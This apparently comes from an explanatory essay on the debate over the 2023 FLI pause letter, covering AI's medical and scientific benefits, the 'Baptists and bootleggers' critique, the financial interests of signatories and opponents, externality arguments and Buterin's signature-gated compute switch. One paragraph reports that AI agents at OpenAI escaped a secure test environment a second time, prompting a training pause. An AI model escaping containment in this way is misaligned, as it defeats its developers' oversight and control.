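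In medicine, the best evidence supports the AEI post's claim about early diagnosis but not its case against the pause. In Sweden's MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, doctors who used AI to read breast scans found 29% more cancers than doctors who worked without it, and had 44% less reading to do. The program was a specialised image reader, which the pause in FLI's letter would not have restricted. Mihov notes that hospitals now want more radiologists because each one can examine many more images with AI. Bostrom expects enormous medical benefits from superintelligence, but he doubts that the systems just before it will quickly reduce death rates, since new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

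AI has changed science faster than it has changed the economy. Carollo and Crane's paper gives three examples of AI speeding up research, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AI coding tools. FLI's pause would have affected the three differently. It would not have held back AlphaFold, which was already in use before FLI wrote its letter. The coding tools now speed up AI research itself, which a pro-progress writer would count as a benefit, though many signatories would see it as the danger.

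The remaining example Carollo and colleagues cite is OpenAI's apparent resolution in 2026 of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. This is the clearest case of a benefit that needed the larger models FLI wanted to hold back, since GPT-4 could not have come close. A six-month pause might have delayed it by up to six months. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for generations, and nobody's health or income is known to have depended on having the answer in 2026 instead of 2027.

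## Whose interests were at stake, and which market-minded people supported a pause

A pause would have delayed some companies' profits and given others time to catch up. In June 2023, Marc Andreessen argued that such interests motivated much of the campaign to restrict AI. He used the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory, which describes how sincere reformers and people who would profit from a restriction come to support the same rule.

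### Yandle's Sunday closing laws

The economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* took its example from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws because they thought it wrong to drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold untaxed liquor illegally, liked them because they had no legal competitors that day. Dwight Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get a ban passed. The Baptists gave politicians a moral reason to vote for it.

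Yandle got the idea from working in government. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed federal rules and expected to teach the regulators some economics. Many of them already knew it, and some companies feared he would get rid of expensive rules that applied to them. A company can benefit from a costly rule if the rule keeps competitors out. Yandle also came to think that regulators try to minimise their own costs, so they prefer simple, uniform rules that are easy to enforce. A limit on the compute in a training run would be such a rule.

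The theory helps explain how a rule gets passed and why it is hard to repeal. It doesn't show that the rule is bad, since alcohol may do all the harm Baptists say it does. The bootleggers are the people who sell a substitute for whatever the rule takes off the market.

### Andreessen's version

Andreessen told Ben Thompson that he wrote *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). The essay illustrates the Baptists-and-bootleggers argument with national Prohibition in the 1920s instead of Sunday closing. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" from startups and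 open-source competitors.

He then counted some of the Baptists as bootleggers. He wrote that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger, and he included staff at universities, think tanks and activist groups. One of his links for this claim leads to a Stanford report on AI. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who published annotations to the essay, objected that the report found many benefits as well as causes for concern.

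Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and said the same banks had since grown much larger. Several of them have, but that alone doesn't show that the law caused their growth.

He also warned that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that both groups deserved an answer on the merits. He answered the fear of extinction by arguing that AI is mathematics and code, which people own and control. Because it is not alive, he argued, it has no goals and will no more decide to kill anyone than a toaster will. He complained that the pessimists had no testable hypothesis and could not say how anyone would know that danger was near.

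Andreessen's complaint about testing is fair, but he offered no test of his own view either. His argument about life misses the warning from Zvi Mowshowitz and others, which assumes only that a system pursues a goal someone gave it. Such a system can escape its makers' control without being alive. In September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its AI agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

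Andreessen promised to discuss the merits, but within a few paragraphs he went back to motives, which have no bearing on whether the warnings about AI are true. He suggested that researchers who warn about their own inventions are boasting about how important their work is, that professional safety experts are "paid to be doomers", and that the movement has become an apocalyptic cult.

The "extreme restrictions" that Andreessen's essay attacks include a ban on AI development, apparently with a link to a New York Times report on FLI's letter, though the essay never names the letter. He argued that enforcing a ban would require totalitarian control of all computers, because anyone can learn to build AI. This is a strong objection to banning AI in general but a weak one to limiting a few very large training runs.

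Apart from Chinese dominance, the only AI risk Andreessen accepted as real was crime and terrorism, which he proposed to counter by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. He wanted large companies and startups to build AI as fast as they could, with no government protection for the large companies and no regulatory barriers for open-source AI.

### Who would have gained from a cap at GPT-4

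Elon Musk looks most like a "bootlegger", someone who supports a restriction because he stands to profit from it. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* cites a Nevada filing that dates the founding of X.AI to 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter. Musk had also bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter, according to an Insider report cited in The Guardian Nigeria's article of the same title. In April, according to Fortune (2023), the Financial Times reported that he was asking investors in his other companies to help fund an AI startup.

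The subject came up in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped found. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked why Musk had not disclosed the new company when he signed. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. That account puts the signing shortly before the incorporation, but the date on the filing shows that the incorporation came first. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Savitt implied Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge.

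Musk stood to gain from a pause because his company had no model yet and could have spent the time building one up to the level of GPT-4. Its first model, Grok, came out in November 2023 and was still weaker than GPT-4. But Musk had warned about AI since at least 2014, long before he had a rival to OpenAI, and he may have expected to gain nothing from the letter. In June 2023 he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his opinion on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*).

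Emad Mostaque's company, Stability AI, was best known for generating images. It was far behind OpenAI in language models, so it would have benefited from a pause. Mostaque may still have been sincere when he said that the race was moving too fast to be safe, given that the creators of the technology themselves considered it a possible existential risk. He said he did not agree with everything in the letter, and Semafor quotes his advice to "take a breath, coordinate and carry on".

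Andreessen's theory predicts that the industry's leader should have been keenest on a restriction, yet Sam Altman did not sign. At MIT in April, he said he really agreed with "parts of the thrust" of the letter, but that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed (Business Today 2023). He also complained that an earlier version had wrongly claimed GPT-5 was already in training. He objected that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 whose safety issues the letter "totally left out" (The Decoder 2023). This last objection is reasonable, since the letter would have let that work continue.

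Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause either, according to Mollman. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a family of models meant to compete with GPT-4 and its successors. A cap might have helped Google by holding back OpenAI, which was ahead, but it could also have delayed Gemini while GPT-4 stayed on sale.

| Company | Position in spring 2023 | Likely effect of a six-month cap | What its head did |
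|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leader, and not yet training GPT-5 | Little cost, and some protection from stronger rivals | Altman did not sign |
| Google | Behind, with a more powerful model on the way | Possible delay to its best answer to GPT-4 | Pichai would not commit |
| Musk's X.AI | No model yet | Free to build up to GPT-4 | Musk signed |
| Stability AI | Far behind in language models | Free to build up to GPT-4 | Mostaque signed |

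A cap would therefore have helped companies that were far behind and hurt any that were about to overtake the leader. It would have both helped and hurt OpenAI. Mowshowitz's list of opponents' objections includes both the fear that government enforcement would keep the current leaders ahead and the fear that a pause would let their rivals catch up. He doubted that OpenAI would lose its lead in six months, and added that the lead was worth protecting for safety's sake only if the company would later give up some of it to pause at the right time.

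Events support him about the six months. The pause would have ended in September 2023, before the first rivals to match GPT-4 came out in February and March 2024. The cartel theory fits much better with Altman's request to the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most powerful models. A licence would cost a startup a much larger share of its income than it would cost OpenAI, and the licensing requirement would have no end date.

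### The opponents' money

If a financial interest discredits a supporter of the pause, it should discredit an opponent too. Jacobs noted that Andreessen questioned everybody's motives except his own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and in March 2023 it led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI. He did not hide this interest, and his essay ends by calling AI engineers heroes whom he and his firm are "thrilled to back". Still, the plan he recommended would leave startups free of regulation, and venture capitalists invest in startups.

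Bill Ackman's hedge fund had bought about $1 billion of shares in Google's parent company by the end of March 2023, around the time he warned against shutting down AI development. Andrew Ng ran a fund that starts AI companies. Two of the three witnesses who criticised the pause in the Senate sold technology to the armed forces, and such companies benefit from an arms race whether or not it is necessary. But Tyler Cowen, Robin Hanson and Ronald Bailey made many of the same arguments with no obvious financial stake.

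An investment in an AI company could reveal little about the investor's view of the pause. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Eric Schmidt took part. Two years later, both had money in the company, but Tallinn signed the letter and Schmidt opposed it. Anthropic was then planning a model well beyond GPT-4, so Tallinn was asking for a delay at a company he had invested in.

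### When the leader asks for a slowdown

The cartel charge became more plausible in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down together. Unlike Musk in 2023, he ran a company that was in the lead. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Such a company has the most to gain if all the competitors keep their current positions.

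Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make them. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers allege the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. They also cite the July statement in which AI employees described the competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

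The subscribers object to a private agreement among competitors to slow down. They do not object if each company slows down by itself, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, linked this objection to the risk of extinction, saying that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving deals between the companies controlled its safety.

Public approval of an essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement, and a slowdown would not obviously raise profits. In an ordinary cartel, companies sell less so that they can charge more. AI companies that delayed their next models would keep selling their current ones, but they would give up the income from better ones and let outsiders catch up. President Trump asked why AI companies would want rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", whereas Andreessen's theory implies that such rules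 would make them rich.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption. The joint promise that FLI wanted is therefore also the kind most suspect under antitrust law.

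### Why some people who like markets supported a pause

Several signatories had made their fortunes by starting technology companies, including Tallinn, Steve Wozniak and Evan Sharp, a co-founder of Pinterest whom TweakTown lists beside Musk and Mostaque. A business career does not prove that someone distrusts regulation, and signatories had many different reasons for supporting the letter. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn endorsed it in a BBC interview because of existential risk. Mowshowitz himself gave the fullest market-minded defence of the letter.

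Mowshowitz agreed with most of what libertarians say about regulation. He called the objection that rules never work as intended and always stifle innovation "usually highly accurate". But he wrote that regulations are "actually kind of great" at slowing things down. He also thought the government would certainly create some kind of AI regulator, so the practical choice was between better and worse ones.

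His reason for making an exception is the standard economic idea of an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who take no part in a transaction. A factory that pollutes a river has no financial reason to consider the harm to people downstream unless somebody makes it pay. A company that trains a dangerous model might impose a risk of death on everyone alive, most of whom are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

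Suppose that a new model would earn its maker $100 billion and carries a 0.1% chance of human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million, which is low by American standards, the expected loss is $8 trillion. If the company has 10,000 owners and employees, their combined share of that loss is only $10 million.

| Whose gains and losses count | Gain | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
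| The company's owners and employees | $100 billion | $10 million | Go ahead |
| Everyone, if the company keeps the whole gain | $100 billion | $8 trillion | Stop |
| Everyone, if the company keeps 2.2% of the gain | About $4.5 trillion | $8 trillion | Stop |

The best reply to Mowshowitz's argument is in the last row. Andreessen wrote that customers capture most of the value of a new technology, and the economist William Nordhaus has estimated that innovators keep only about 2.2% of it. Benefits can be externalities too, and a company that ignores them will develop AI too slowly. With these numbers, going ahead would be right if the chance of extinction were below about one in 1,760. We can't use economics to determine whether AI development is too fast or too slow without an estimate of the danger.

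Libertarians normally rely on the courts to deal with externalities. This works when a factory pollutes a river, because the victims can sue and the factory can pay. No court could remedy human extinction, so Mowshowitz, who would usually leave a new product to the market, wanted AI development restrained before it caused harm.

Libertarian philosophy can allow a pause on risky work. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may forbid an activity that puts others at too much risk, provided they compensate anyone whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. He gave the example of barring people with epilepsy from driving. Nozick had everyday activities in mind, so his principle probably would not have required compensating OpenAI for a six-month delay to GPT-5.

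But one reader on the forum LessWrong, who considered signing FLI's letter, could not get past the fact that a market failure does not guarantee that government will do better. He liked the "AI summer" and the proposal to make present systems safer. He objected to the complaint about "unelected tech leaders" because he often trusted their judgement more than elected politicians'. He also thought the threat of a government moratorium was closer to chaos than to anything sensible.

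After sleeping on it, he decided not to sign. He preferred that people worried about AI be able to argue with the few executives who made the decisions, rather than face a bureaucracy where nobody could change anything. He said that realistic, concrete stories of how government involvement could go well might change his mind. The letter contained none, and FLI's later policy brief listed institutions without explaining why they would stay competent or honest.

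In May 2023, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a generally pro-market and pro-technology think tank, called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. The leading companies would share their plans with the government in confidence and would have to train and test dangerous models in secure facilities. This would have been a much larger state intervention than FLI's pause, but it would have let the research continue.

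### Buterin's defensive technology and his soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, tried to avoid choosing between stopping and going at full speed. He had given FLI cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021, far more than Musk gave it. Yet he did not call for a pause in *My techno-optimism*, published in November 2023. He wrote that too many plans to save the world involved giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping that they would use it wisely.

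Buterin thought that most technology had been very good for people and that delaying it usually did a lot of harm. He made an exception for AI because it might become more intelligent than humans and take control from them, and he put the chance of a catastrophe at about 10%. He proposed speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, an idea he called d/acc. The *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and *acc* stands for acceleration. Examples include better ventilation and vaccines against engineered diseases, software that is harder to break into, and tools that help people check what they read.

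Andreessen had also asked governments and companies to use AI for defence. But he wanted defence and everything else to advance at full speed together, while Buterin wanted the defences to arrive before the most dangerous capabilities. A market may not produce the defences first by itself, since clean air and secure software protect many people who never pay for them.

In January 2025 Buterin went further in *d/acc: one year later*. He thought AI might become superintelligent within a few years, before defensive technology was ready. His first choice was liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI. If that proved too weak, he would support a "soft pause" that cut the world's available industrial-scale compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

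Buterin sketched how it might work:

1. Manufacturers build a small trusted chip into every large AI computer.
2. The computer runs only if the chip receives three digital signatures each week, one from each of three international bodies.
3. The same signatures work for every machine, so the signers cannot keep one company's computers running while they switch off another's.
4. If any of the three stops signing, all the machines stop.

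The measure would exempt consumer devices, but it would still be far harsher than FLI's pause, because it would affect the computers that run existing products as well as those that train new ones. It would also need China's cooperation and hardware that manufacturers have not installed in most of the world's AI computers.

The design addresses the fear of bootleggers unusually well, because an all-or-nothing switch gives the signers no way to sell exemptions or protect a favoured company. But it would let any one of three bodies turn off most of the world's AI, which is a lot of power for someone with Buterin's suspicions to hand over.
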